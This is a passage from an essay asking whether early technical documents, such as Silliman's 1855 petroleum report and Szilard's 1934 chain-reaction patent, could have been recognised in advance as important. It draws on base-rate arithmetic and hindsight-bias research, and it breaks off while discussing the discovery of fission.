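# Whether early technical reports that reveal a technology's future can be recognised in advance

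## The claim, and what recognising a report in advance would mean

A few technical documents are known as early announcements of a technology. In 1855 the chemist Benjamin Silliman Jr. reported on what distillation could make of Pennsylvania petroleum. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. Here, "signal report" means an early technical document from which, in hindsight, a reader could have foreseen the technology's later importance. Recognising a signal report in advance means identifying it using only what people knew when it appeared, before the technology had proved itself.

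The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel grouped these three together in *Notes*, his remarks on the first part of *The Prize*, Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry. He wrote that now and then someone produces a report or paper with such large implications that anyone who reads it ahead of everybody else "can see the future". He says this in passing and doesn't argue for it, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. But his wording assumes that early access is all a reader needs to have foresight. That holds only if the reader can tell such a report from the others, most of which lead nowhere.

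One of his examples also needs correcting. Patel refers to a 1931 paper by Szilard, but nobody had found the neutron by then, so nobody could have described a neutron chain reaction on an experimental basis. Ernest Rutherford had conjectured a neutral particle, which he pictured as a proton and an electron bound together. *Possible Existence of a Neutron* (Chadwick, 1932), a letter published in *Nature* that February after about two weeks of experiments, provided the evidence; according to the American Physical Society, a more definite paper followed in May. The neutron suited Szilard's purpose because it has no charge and so penetrates much further into matter than a proton does. Szilard, in a recollection quoted by the Atomic Archive, placed his idea in October 1933. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article puts it in September 1933 and dates his first patent application to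 12 March 1934. The resulting British patent was secret, so an outsider in the mid-1930s could not have read it.

"Seeing the future" can mean seeing that a technology will matter, what people will use it for, or when. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another, as Patel's notes on oil show. For roughly the industry's first sixty years, people burned oil mainly in lamps. Its other major use, fuelling cars, arrived only when Ford began mass-producing them in the 1910s. Before then, it was a real question whether Edison's light bulb would bankrupt Standard Oil. A reader in 1855 who foresaw a large lamp-oil business would have been right about petroleum's importance and its first use, but might still have sold out when electric light arrived. Patel suspects that the uses people can think of for AI today will be to its eventual uses what lamp kerosene was to the later uses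 of oil. If so, the foresight available is narrower than his phrase suggests, and amounts to little more than seeing that the technology will matter.

Predicting the timing is harder still. Szilard recalled thinking that a chain reaction might be possible if someone could find an element that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Which element, if any, would do this was a missing quantity, meaning something the outcome depended on but the report did not measure. While such a quantity is unknown, the report gives no date, and what it describes may never happen.

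It also matters who is trying to recognise the report. An author knows the failed attempts and unwritten hunches behind the text, and has strong motives to believe in it. First readers, such as a client or a colleague, can question the author. An outsider who finds the report a year later has only the text and whatever has happened since. Someone using a systematic method applies the same rule, such as a checklist or a statistical model, to every report. Szilard's belief in his own idea is evidence about authors, so it gives little support to Patel's claim, which concerns a reader, and none to the hope of a method.

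### Hit rate, precision and the base rate

Judging a method for picking out signal reports requires at least two measures. The hit rate (also called recall) is the share of all signal reports that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged reports that turn out to be signal reports. Both are needed because a method can get a perfect hit rate by flagging every report, which is useless, or perfect precision by flagging a single safe case in a decade, which misses nearly every signal report. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of signal reports among all reports of the same kind. The value of recognising a signal report depends on the lead time, which is how long before its importance is plain to everyone someone recognises it.

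Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the share of ordinary reports that the method flags by mistake. Then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The following figures are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. Out of 100,000 technical reports, 10 are signal reports, a base rate of 0.01%. A test flags 90% of the signal reports and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, which would be a remarkable performance for any reader. It correctly flags 9 reports and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Only about 0.9% of the roughly 1,009 flagged reports are signal reports.

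Now let a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, go over the flagged pile.

| | Signal reports left | Other reports left | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% | 100% |
| After the first test | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| After the second test | about 8 | about 10 | about 45% | 81% |

The low precision is almost entirely due to false alarms. If the first test caught every signal report, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For a single test with the original hit rate to reach even odds, it could wrongly flag no more than about 9 of the 99,990 ordinary reports.

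The value of the second test depends heavily on its being independent of the first. Two experts who read the same text and share the same training will tend to be misled by the same attractive failures, so the second reading removes far fewer than 99% of the false alarms. Independent evidence usually has to come from outside the report, such as from a replication, a first well or a larger model. Getting that evidence takes time, which shortens the lead time.

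Whether 0.9% is a poor result depends on what the reader wants to do with the flagged reports. Cutting 100,000 reports to about a thousand greatly helps someone deciding what to read next, because a flagged report is about ninety times more likely to matter than one drawn at random. But 0.9% is far too low for someone who must stake a career or a fortune on each flagged report.

A study of diplomatic records shows the same effect on real documents. Risi et al. (2019) examined 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them (0.09%) for the official record of American foreign policy. To measure how important contemporaries thought each cable was, the researchers scored it on its handling instructions, its classification and whether its sender had marked it for high-level attention. They then tested how well the score identified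 the chosen cables, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and hit rate. The best F1 was 0.86 with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, but 0.05 on the full collection. The contemporaries' judgements were the same in both tests, so the drop came from the lower base rate.

Risi and colleagues wanted to test an argument by the philosopher Arthur Danto, which Scientific American (2019) dates to 1965. Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far. He argued that even this chronicler cannot tell which events are historic, because that depends on later events. As a stand-in for the chronicler, they trained a statistical model on the text and markings of the earlier cables and tested it on those of 1979. On the full set for that year, the model identified 27 of the chosen cables with 173 false alarms, while the contemporaries' markings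 identified 17 with 753. The model's precision was 13.5%, against 2.2% for the markings, so it did much better than the contemporaries, but most of the cables it picked were still false alarms.

These figures probably understate how good the diplomats' judgement was. The historians had no need to print every cable about the same event, so some of the "false alarms" concerned important matters. Eight of the ten cables with the highest contemporary scores were about the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution. A model's failure also does not prove Danto's point about every possible observer. But the dependence on the base rate is arithmetic, so it applies to technical reports as much as to cables.

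### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads Silliman's report today already knows about the oil industry, and people tend to judge an outcome more foreseeable once they know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) designed experiments to measure this tendency, called hindsight bias, and a medical journal reprinted his paper in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and others described a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated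 how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. A false report of a Gurka victory raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across all the passages, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more a report of it multiplied its odds.

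The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and this part of the experiment is the closest to the problem of reading old technical reports. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, readers who weren't given an ending rated it 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. The ending changed which facts seemed relevant. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the surprise at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

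Some of this change could be sensible. If wars of this type recurred, news of one more British win would be a good reason to raise the estimate for the next. The error is failing to notice the change, which two further experiments examined. In one, eighty students were told an outcome and asked to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known. In the other, 94 students had to guess what students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. So the students could not set aside what they knew, either when answering for themselves or when guessing how others had answered. Judging that "any competent reader in 1855 should have seen it" requires working out what someone who did not know the outcome would have thought.

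Memory is biased in the same way. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. According to a text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84% of the subjects showed this bias, and it was stronger after three to six months than after two weeks. Someone's later claim to have seen at once what a paper meant is therefore weak evidence, and a letter, a bet or a purchase from the time is much better.

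Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on the subject, although such a count measures interest as much as truth. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 of a standard deviation. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between the groups; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. FORRT, a network for reproducible research, lists a second failure, by Pinto (2024), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of its replication atlas. However, Pinto's abstract matches that of Seda and colleagues almost word for word, so the two may well rest on the same data.

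The bias also appears in judgements about scientific results, which are closer to the present question than frontier wars. Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment on such judgements by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The direction of the bias therefore seems fairly certain, but its size in any given setting does not.

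Meuer (2022) points to earlier work that documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, so a reader who consults a history to escape his own hindsight bias may pick up the historian's. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) names patent evaluation and historical analysis among the practical fields in which researchers have implicated the bias. He concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it, which is the best reason to go through what Silliman's or Szilard's contemporaries knew, document by document.

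### Selection on the outcome

Patel chose his examples because the technologies succeeded, so even a reader without hindsight bias could not use them to test his claim. This is called selection on the outcome, and it leaves out similar cases that failed.

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, worked out the consequences for business. The firms one can observe at any time are survivors, and books and the business press favour the successful ones. In his example, as described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), firms with risky strategies end up doing either very well or very badly, and cautious firms always end up in the middle. Anyone who looks only at the successes will associate risk with success, because the risky firms that did badly have closed or changed course, and information about what they tried becomes scarce.

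Bold technical reports raise the same problem as risky strategies. Silliman, Szilard and Kaplan all described something large on limited evidence, but their success doesn't show that reports like theirs are the ones to watch. In the invented example above, all three would be among the 9 hits. People don't remember the thousand false alarms, many of them perhaps just as bold and careful, because nothing came of them. One can't calculate precision from hits alone, and one can't calculate a hit rate either, because the list also leaves out overlooked signal reports.

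Close histories of the three documents can therefore show what a reader knew at the time, but not how often such a reader would have been wrong. Comparable reports that failed or went unnoticed provide part of the missing comparison, but not an error rate. Theories of why importance is hard to see can explain errors but not how common they are. Citation, patent and stock-market records cover enough cases to count, but they measure attention and price rather than understanding. Tests of reviewers, forecasters and language models can measure hit rate and precision directly, though mostly for successes smaller and nearer in time than oil or the atomic bomb.

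## Silliman's oil reports of 1855 and 1864–65

Benjamin Silliman Jr. wrote his 1855 report for George Bissell and Jonathan Eveleth, two New York lawyers who wanted to sell shares in an oil spring. They were buying about a hundred acres near Titusville, in western Pennsylvania, from a lumber firm whose workmen used the oil to light the sawmill and grease the machinery. *The Beginnings of the Petroleum Industry* (Giddens, 1941) contains 72 letters and papers from the venture that show what the report's first readers knew and did.

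In the autumn of 1853 Francis Brewer, a physician and a partner in the lumber firm, took a bottle of the oil to Dartmouth College. O. P. Hubbard, who taught chemistry there, called it valuable but thought it could hardly become an article of commerce because nobody could get it in large quantities. Bissell saw the same bottle a few weeks later and was far more hopeful. Coal oil, a lamp oil distilled from coal, was just coming onto the market in the eastern states, and Bissell and Dixi Crosby of Dartmouth's medical school discussed whether petroleum could do the same job if someone could find enough of it.

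The idea of burning petroleum in lamps did not come from Silliman. According to Financial History (2021), a man named Kier was already distilling lamp oil from crude oil around the time Abraham Gesner was perfecting his "kerosene" from coal and shale. Anyone who had seen a coal-oil lamp in 1854 could have guessed that petroleum might be used for lighting too.

Bissell and Eveleth needed a report because investors in New Haven, Connecticut, wanted someone to inspect the land and a chemist to analyse the oil before they put in money. The two lawyers hired Luther Atwood of Boston and Silliman, a professor at Yale. In November 1854 they told Brewer that they would have several of the country's best chemists analyse the oil and would "make use of their reports". In *Oil on the Brain*, the opening chapter of *The Prize*, Yergin suggests that Silliman's distinguished name mattered to the investors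 perhaps even more than his analysis.

Anyone who had read the promoters' letters would have had good reason to distrust the promoters. Crosby's son Albert, an early partner, wrote of having stock books ready for "a gullable public". Bissell asked Brewer to tell inquirers that the land had cost $25,000, when it had cost $5,000, because he thought the stock would be impossible to sell if the real price came out.

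Atwood reported first, praising the oil's quality and listing uses for it. Two chemists therefore reached favourable conclusions about the same oil, which suggests that its chemical value was fairly easy to establish once someone paid for the work.

### The analysis of 1855

Petroleum is a mixture of liquids that boil at different temperatures. In fractional distillation, a chemist heats the mixture slowly and collects each part separately as it boils off. According to Thomson's biographical article *Silliman, Benjamin, Jr*, European chemists used this method on such mixtures, but few Americans did.

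Silliman heated a weighed quantity of oil in a glass vessel, holding it at a steady temperature until nothing more distilled. He then raised the temperature by 25 degrees and repeated the step, weighing each product. In a letter of 21 December 1854, he reported that the first product had distilled at 250 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) and was colourless, thin and light. The last, at about 450 degrees, was pale amber and heavier, and at zero it was about as thick as olive oil. A note dated 9 January 1855 records that he had produced six oils, which made up 50% of the crude, and that he expected to recover at least 75 or 80%. In the finished report, dated 16 April 1855, he wrote that a simple process could turn nearly all of the raw oil into useful products.

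Silliman hadn't expected lamp fuel to be the oil's main use. In early November, Bissell reported Silliman's opinion that the oil would be more valuable in "the arts", meaning manufacturing, than as a medicine, lamp fuel or lubricant. By 1 March, Silliman had met "unexpected success" in burning the distilled product and wanted to compare its light with that of rival fuels. He asked his clients for sperm oil from whales, colza oil from rapeseed, and the type of candle that gas companies used as a standard. He also asked for two matching Carcel lamps, the mechanical lamps used in first-class lighthouses, and two matching lamps for camphene, a turpentine-based fuel. With matched lamps, a difference in brightness would come from the fuel.

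Petroleum worked better in some lamps than in others. Silliman doubted that it would suit the Carcel lamp, and in April Anson Sheldon, a retired minister who was selling the company's shares, confirmed that it did not work well there. It burned well in the camphene lamps. Silliman had described the light as smokeless, strong and closer to daylight than any artificial light he had seen. In the report he recommended the oil for the Argand burner, where he found it gave a most perfect flame.

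The title of the printed pamphlet, *Report on the Rock Oil, or Petroleum, from Venango Co., Pennsylvania* (1855), adds "with special reference to its use for illumination and other purposes". It ran to twenty pages. According to Thomson, Silliman proposed four products:

- kerosene, a cheap and safe lamp oil
- paraffin, which made better candles than tallow
- lubricants to replace animal grease
- a high-quality lighting gas, made by passing crude oil through heated coke

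For the lightest fraction, gasoline, he could suggest no use.

For about fifty years the industry depended on the other products, which it prepared and purified by methods Silliman had suggested. Gasoline became important only with the internal combustion engine, although the light part of the oil had smaller uses in the meantime. For example, Erni's *Coal Oil and Petroleum* (1865) described naphtha or benzine, a thin, volatile liquid from coal oil, as a substitute for turpentine. Even a careful reader of Silliman's report in 1855 would have learned about the light fraction only that it existed and that an able chemist didn't know what to do with it.

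In the December letter, nearly four months before he finished, Silliman also wrote, "I think I can promise you that the result will meet your expectations." Promising a good result to a client who needed one does not make him look independent. But he already had several of the distilled oils in front of him, and he was more careful afterwards than the sentence suggests. He changed his mind about the best use of the oil, and in March he decided not to issue a preliminary report until he had made the light comparisons. On balance the letters make the 1855 analysis more credible, but someone who had only the pamphlet could not have known what was in them.

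### How much oil there was

Silliman's work could show what a gallon of petroleum was worth, but not how much petroleum there was. He mentioned places where similar fluids came to the surface, including Baku, Parma, India and the Ohio River, and said that the Titusville oil, unlike the others, did not harden when exposed to air. None of this showed what lay under the company's land. Sheldon saw the gap as soon as he had the report, and wrote on 23 April 1855 that "the question now at issue is the quantity of the raw material."

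The known yields were discouraging. The lumber firm's spring gave three or four gallons a day, occasionally six. Brewer told the lawyers that the farm, properly managed, could yield 1,000 barrels a year. But after they took over, the man working the springs collected only a few barrels in a season, which the company sold at $1.50 a gallon to people who retailed it as medicine.

The investors did try to find out more. In November 1854 Eveleth went to Titusville, where a clerk threw earth into the water below the mill to show him the oil floating up. He came back predicting a large business. The New Haven investors made a more serious attempt in July 1855, when the manufacturer Asahel Pierpont went out with Sheldon. They had 25 or 30 holes dug across 15 or 20 acres, nearly all four feet deep or less, and found traces of oil in every one. Sheldon estimated that each hole would yield between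 two quarts and four gallons a day. Pierpont told his friends that the oil was there and he was satisfied.

At the top of that range, thirty holes would have given 120 gallons a day. Four years later a single drilled well on the same land gave 1,000 to 1,200 gallons a day. Pierpont was right that there was plenty of oil, but his evidence did not show this because he had measured only what seeped to the surface.

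There was some evidence of what lay deeper. Men boring for brine to make salt had struck petroleum in several states. Some of these wells dated from before 1810, according to *Petroleum and natural gas*, and their owners thought the oil a great misfortune because it ruined the brine. Bissell's own papers include an undated description of the Titusville land, according to which men boring for salt near Pittsburgh found oil at 40 feet. In this account, a "Mr. Keyer", evidently Kier, bought it all, distilled it and made a fortune selling it as a substitute for whale oil, until the supply ran out.

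A well-informed reader in 1855 therefore had reason to think that drilling might produce much more oil than digging, and that the flow might soon stop. Nobody could tell from documents which would happen, since apparently nobody had yet drilled a well in America to find petroleum. But the reader could have worked out what to test, and the test was cheap compared with the company's nominal capital of $250,000. When drilling finally began, the steam engine cost $500 and the man in charge asked for another $1,000. The report was a good reason to pay for a test well, but a much weaker reason to buy shares at their face value of $25.

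### What the first readers did

The promoters struggled to get the report. They had to replace Silliman's apparatus, which had exploded during the work, and his bill came to $526.08. *Chemical Report Of Seep Oil*, an account on the Petroleum History Institute's website, says this included $100 he should have received at the outset. As nobody had paid him, he left the report with a friend in New York, to hold until the company had arranged payment. Sheldon tried to borrow $226.08 in April, and in June Eveleth wrote that he had to find $300 more. Together the two sums equal the bill, so the friend probably released the report against a part payment. Eveleth said he had raised the money on his own security.

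By 11 May the pamphlet was circulating among New Haven's wealthy men, and Sheldon thought it made a "decidedly favorable" impression. But they still wouldn't buy shares. Many had lost money through frauds at New York companies, and under New York law shareholders could be personally liable for a company's debts. On 22 May Eveleth was prepared to sell out at a dollar a share.

Two readers outside New Haven were blunter. Charles Richmond, a merchant who held the lawyers' unpaid notes for the land, said he had no confidence in them as businessmen and would not have given a dollar for the stock under their management. Brewer's father, Ebenezer, had called his son's partners "a set of Sharpers" in March. After receiving a copy of the report, he wrote on 4 June that he did not consider the stock "worth a straw".

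In the letters that Giddens printed, none of the doubters disputed Silliman's chemistry after the report came out. They objected to the promoters and the company's legal position, and they wanted to know how much oil there was. Some of these worries proved justified. The lawyers failed to pay their notes when they fell due, and nobody produced oil in quantity for another four years. Ebenezer Brewer judged the shares reasonably but missed the importance of the oil.

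The New Haven investors joined after the promoters set up a new company under Connecticut law in September 1855, with Silliman as president. Its 12,000 shares had a total face value of $300,000, but Eveleth planned to raise $30,000, or $2.50 a share, and to accept some of that in the stock of other companies. So the people best placed to judge the report were willing to pay about a tenth of face value. They were also still unsure what to sell. In October Sheldon was excited about watch oil and a patent medicine, and asked Bissell to look through his Latin and Greek dictionaries for an impressive name. The next April, the New Haven railroad was testing the oil as a lubricant.

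Little happened for the next two years and more, and a ten-year lease to a New York firm came to nothing. In January 1858 the company leased the land to two men, one of whom was Edwin Drake. Drake had bought a little stock on the advice of James Townsend, a New Haven banker, and later recalled deciding that Townsend had sold it to him "in trying to get out himself". He wrote this in 1872, after falling out with the others, so it is weak evidence of what Townsend thought.

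At Titusville, Drake first tried digging. In August 1858 his men struck oil and water together, and the water drove them out of the pit. He consulted salt and oil men at Tarentum, ordered an engine and turned to drilling. The well was complete on 27 August 1859, four years and four months after Silliman dated his report. By November it was producing 1,000 to 1,200 gallons a day. The oil cost about one cent a gallon to produce and sold for 80 cents to a dollar. Farms where nobody had found oil were selling for $200 or $300 an acre. The new supply soon made coal oil unprofitable, as Erni recorded, and the owners of coal-oil works converted them into petroleum refineries.

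Bissell recognised the possibility in advance and acted on it, but he recognised it when he saw the bottle, before Silliman had analysed anything. He used the report mainly to persuade others. Early recognition also didn't guarantee a profit. Bissell complained in November 1859 that he and Eveleth would have become the richest men in New York if they had kept their land, and Drake's stock, by his own account, became worthless.

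### The California reports

In 1864 Silliman wrote about oil again, this time California's. The state already had a geological survey, but its director, Josiah Whitney, and his assistant William Brewer had little desire to help mining promoters, according to Testa's *Geological Perceptions Regarding the Prospects of Oil and Mineral Resources in California*. In April promoters approached Silliman instead. His report that year was enthusiastic. *First California Petroleum Map*, a map dealer's description of the report, quotes his view that the promise of Buenaventura, on the southern coast, was "far better than it was in the Pennsylvania or Ohio regions".

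People acted on this report much faster than on the 1855 one. The Civil War had cut kerosene shipments from the east, and the Pacific Petroleum Geologist Newsletter (2024) credits the shortage and the report with starting the state's first drilling boom in 1865. By then Drake's well had shown that drilling could produce oil in bulk, so a similar report from the same chemist would have seemed worth backing.

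Such reports were common. Thomson says that Silliman, his father and most other American academics supplemented small salaries with outside commissions. Nobody can easily work out how many of these reports proved right, partly because many were private. The selected bibliography of Silliman's work omits many of his reports for clients. The fees could be large. Silliman testified in 1876 that he had received $25,000 for two trips to a silver mine in Utah, less than half what his enemies had claimed.

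*Professor Silliman's Report upon the Oil Property of the Philadelphia and California Petroleum Company*, one of the California reports, is an example of the genre. Silliman signed it on 15 March 1865. The company owned 182,432 acres. Silliman listed the places where oil, tar or gas came to the surface, and analysed a five-gallon sample from one of them. He distilled 1,000 measures of the oil, the first half in glass and the rest in an iron retort, and recovered 960. He estimated that a manufacturer would get 20% light oil, 46% burning oil and 30% lubricating oil, and that the share of burning oil might rise to 60%.

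Two other chemists supported Silliman. One of them, C. M. Warren, recovered 93.8% of his sample. Burning oil made up about 42% of the original crude, and Warren thought that mixing in some of the neighbouring fractions could raise this to more than half. He had seen no oil that burned better.

The rest of the document reads more like an advertisement. Silliman praised the climate, the soil and the prospects for wine, and congratulated the company on its estate. The engineer Williamson added survey notes from the 1850s promising gold, coal, iron and cinnabar (mercury ore). Williamson's notes also accompany *Professor Silliman's Report upon the Oil Property of the Pacific Coast Petroleum Company*, another of Silliman's reports from the same year, on land in a different county.

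It then emerged that someone had doctored, or "salted", an oil sample on which Silliman had based part of his judgement about California. The company that promoters had formed on the strength of his 1864 report failed, and so did gold and silver companies that his reports had helped to launch. Whitney accused him of swindling the public for large fees. He and William Brewer continued to campaign against Silliman, on and off, until Silliman died in 1885. They failed to get him expelled from the National Academy of Sciences. He had to resign from Yale College in 1870 but kept his post in the medical faculty.

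Silliman promised to investigate the sample but never explained what he had found. Thomson reports a later suspicion that he was protecting his brother-in-law, John Church. She is a sympathetic biographer and blames his optimism and gullibility rather than dishonesty. Whitney also had interests at stake, because he and Brewer had publicly said that southern California had no oil, and he feared that Silliman's opinion would endanger the survey. Whitney was wrong about the oil, and in the late 1870s drillers with better methods and machinery made rich strikes in southern California.

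### Could a reader have told them apart?

Silliman wrote for the same type of client in 1855 and 1865, and much of the chemistry was similar. The table compares the Titusville report with the one for the Philadelphia company.

| | Titusville, April 1855 | California, March 1865 |
|---|---|---|
| Other chemists | Atwood, favourable | Two, both favourable |
| Oil tested | Oil shipped from the Titusville springs | Five gallons from one surface spring |
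| Lamp tests | Planned comparison with rival fuels | No measured comparison |
| Quantity of oil | Not established | Inferred from surface oil and gas |
| Strength of the conclusion | "much ground for encouragement" | "beyond all doubt" |

Several obvious rules would have failed to pick out the better report, the one from 1855. A reader who trusted eminent chemists would have accepted both reports, while one who distrusted paid experts would have rejected both. Anyone who checked the promoters' honesty would have doubted the 1855 report, given what Bissell and Eveleth were saying about the price of their land. Agreement among chemists would have slightly favoured the California report, but three analyses of the same oil can agree and all be misleading if someone has tampered with it before it reached the laboratory.

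The best warning in the 1865 text is that Silliman's claim went beyond his evidence. He wrote that his chemical results established that "you possess a crude Petroleum in abundance on your estate", but distilling five gallons of oil cannot show how much is in the ground. He also suggested that the oil evaporating off the Santa Barbara coast might equal the output of every well in the United States, which he had no means of measuring. In 1855 he had drawn a narrower conclusion about the products his clients could make from their oil, and his experiments supported it.

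A sceptical reader might also have questioned the sample. Silliman explained that oil exposed to the Californian air quickly lost its thinner parts and turned into asphalt. Yet his five-gallon sample, taken from a surface spring, was as thin as water and smelled strongly of naphtha, and a fifth of it distilled as light oil. He concluded that fresh oil from a well would be better still, but someone might instead have added refined oil to the sample. Readers could not tell which from the text alone, and it is uncertain whether this was the sample that was doctored. Warren thought the smell set this oil apart from Pennsylvania petroleum, which would have reassured many readers.

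A man named Gilbert had been refining surface oil in the same region on a small scale. Investors would have learned more about the immediate prospects from a sample of his oil than from three careful analyses of oil that someone else had collected. The chemist Samuel Peckham, who visited in 1866, wrote that Gilbert's results were variable and that a sample of his burning oil "would not at present command a sale", according to *Lyon's Station Refinery*, a local history page.

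Checking whether a report's claims go beyond its evidence is therefore sensible, and here it favours the right report, the one from 1855. But this test is easy to choose once we know about the salted sample, and we can't tell from two reports by one man how often it works.

It is also unclear whether the California reports should count as failures. In 1866 they looked like the work of a fool or a swindler. By 1880 their main prediction, that southern California had a great deal of oil, had come true, despite Whitney's confident denial. But Silliman was probably wrong about how soon ordinary drilling would pay. An investor who believed him in 1865 would have had to wait more than ten years for the rich strikes, and the California Petroleum Company, for which he had written in 1864, did not last that long.

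## The chain-reaction documents of 1933 to 1940

In 1933 Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had observed, whereas Silliman had analysed a liquid he had in front of him. In a chain reaction, each event sets off at least one more of the same kind. Chemists already knew of such reactions among molecules, and Szilard thought neutrons might carry one from nucleus to nucleus. A nucleus would absorb one neutron and release two, each of which could strike another nucleus. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so a nuclear chain reaction might produce power or an explosion.

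The reaction keeps going only if each neutron leads, on average, to at least one new neutron after losses. In a hypothetical reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons, about 5 would remain after fifty steps if the average were 0.9, and there would be about 117,000 if it were 1.1. A small difference in the average can therefore decide whether the idea works. Nobody could measure this average until 1939, because nobody knew of an element in which the reaction might happen.

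### Rutherford and thirty years of speculation

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the time was "talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, traced how scientists and newspapers had discussed atomic energy up to then, and their history makes the remark look more sensible than its reputation suggests.

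The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with fast protons at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. Each split released a great deal of energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about such machines, but he was less certain in private. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy.

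By 1933 the public had heard thirty years of promises about atomic energy. In 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to harness atomic energy eventually, but only after they had travelled to the moon. None of these forecasts had come true, so a reader who dismissed each new one would have been right so far.

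When the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's speech, three agreed with him. But Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called releasing atomic energy "purely a matter of marksmanship" and meant to keep trying. The optimists of 1933 were right that it could be done, but mostly for the wrong reasons, because it required a new kind of reaction rather than better aim at the old ones.

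### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard filed several British patent applications, starting in the spring of 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that their claims were conditional, saying that a nuclear process could release a lot of energy if it multiplied neutrons. Szilard knew of no such process, and no experiment supported the ones he proposed. He imagined something like artificial radioactivity, which Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie had just discovered in Paris, and relied partly on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons.

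Szilard thought beryllium, and later indium, was promising, but neither works. He was wrong about beryllium partly because the atomic masses published at the time made the reaction appear to release energy. His application of March 1934 also mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking down, though he did not expect their nuclei to split in two. A reader of the application had no good reason to pick out uranium, the right element, from the wrong ones.

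Very few people could read the patent. According to Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard asked the government to keep it secret and warned of a small but real chance of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The War Office (1935) turned him down once, then invited him to explain his ideas at its research department in Woolwich on 27 September. On 8 October it wrote that it still saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". Szilard then assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which kept it from publication. AI Impacts, a research project, says the War Office had accepted the patent by 1936, but the War Office's letter makes this unlikely.

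The Admiralty's acceptance of Szilard's secret patent is weak evidence that anyone there believed him, because secrecy required very little of the Admiralty and nobody paid for experiments. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's real aim was funding, and that he used the secret patent to force military and technical officials to look closely at the idea. Weart thinks he wanted to control how others used the idea. Both motives are plausible, but the patent did little to achieve either aim.

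Szilard also approached British physicists. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then proposing. They also suspected him of wanting to make money, and they disliked the idea of secret science. In 1935 he complained to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late to act. He was right, but someone whose idea would never work could have made the same complaint.

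Someone could still reasonably have paid to test Szilard's idea. He planned to bombard one element after another with neutrons and look for any that gave off more. Wellerstein calls this "not a terrible idea", although Szilard was starting far from uranium and was not an especially good experimenter. According to Weart, he had nearly reached uranium when others discovered fission. The idea was therefore a bit like petroleum in 1855, in that there was too little evidence to bet heavily on it but enough to justify a cheap experiment. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad he had not begun the search in Britain, because an earlier success might have given Germany the bomb first.

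### Noddack's suggestion and the discovery of fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity. The obvious explanation was that they had made elements heavier than uranium. Fermi thought it too early to say so, but the Italian press announced it.

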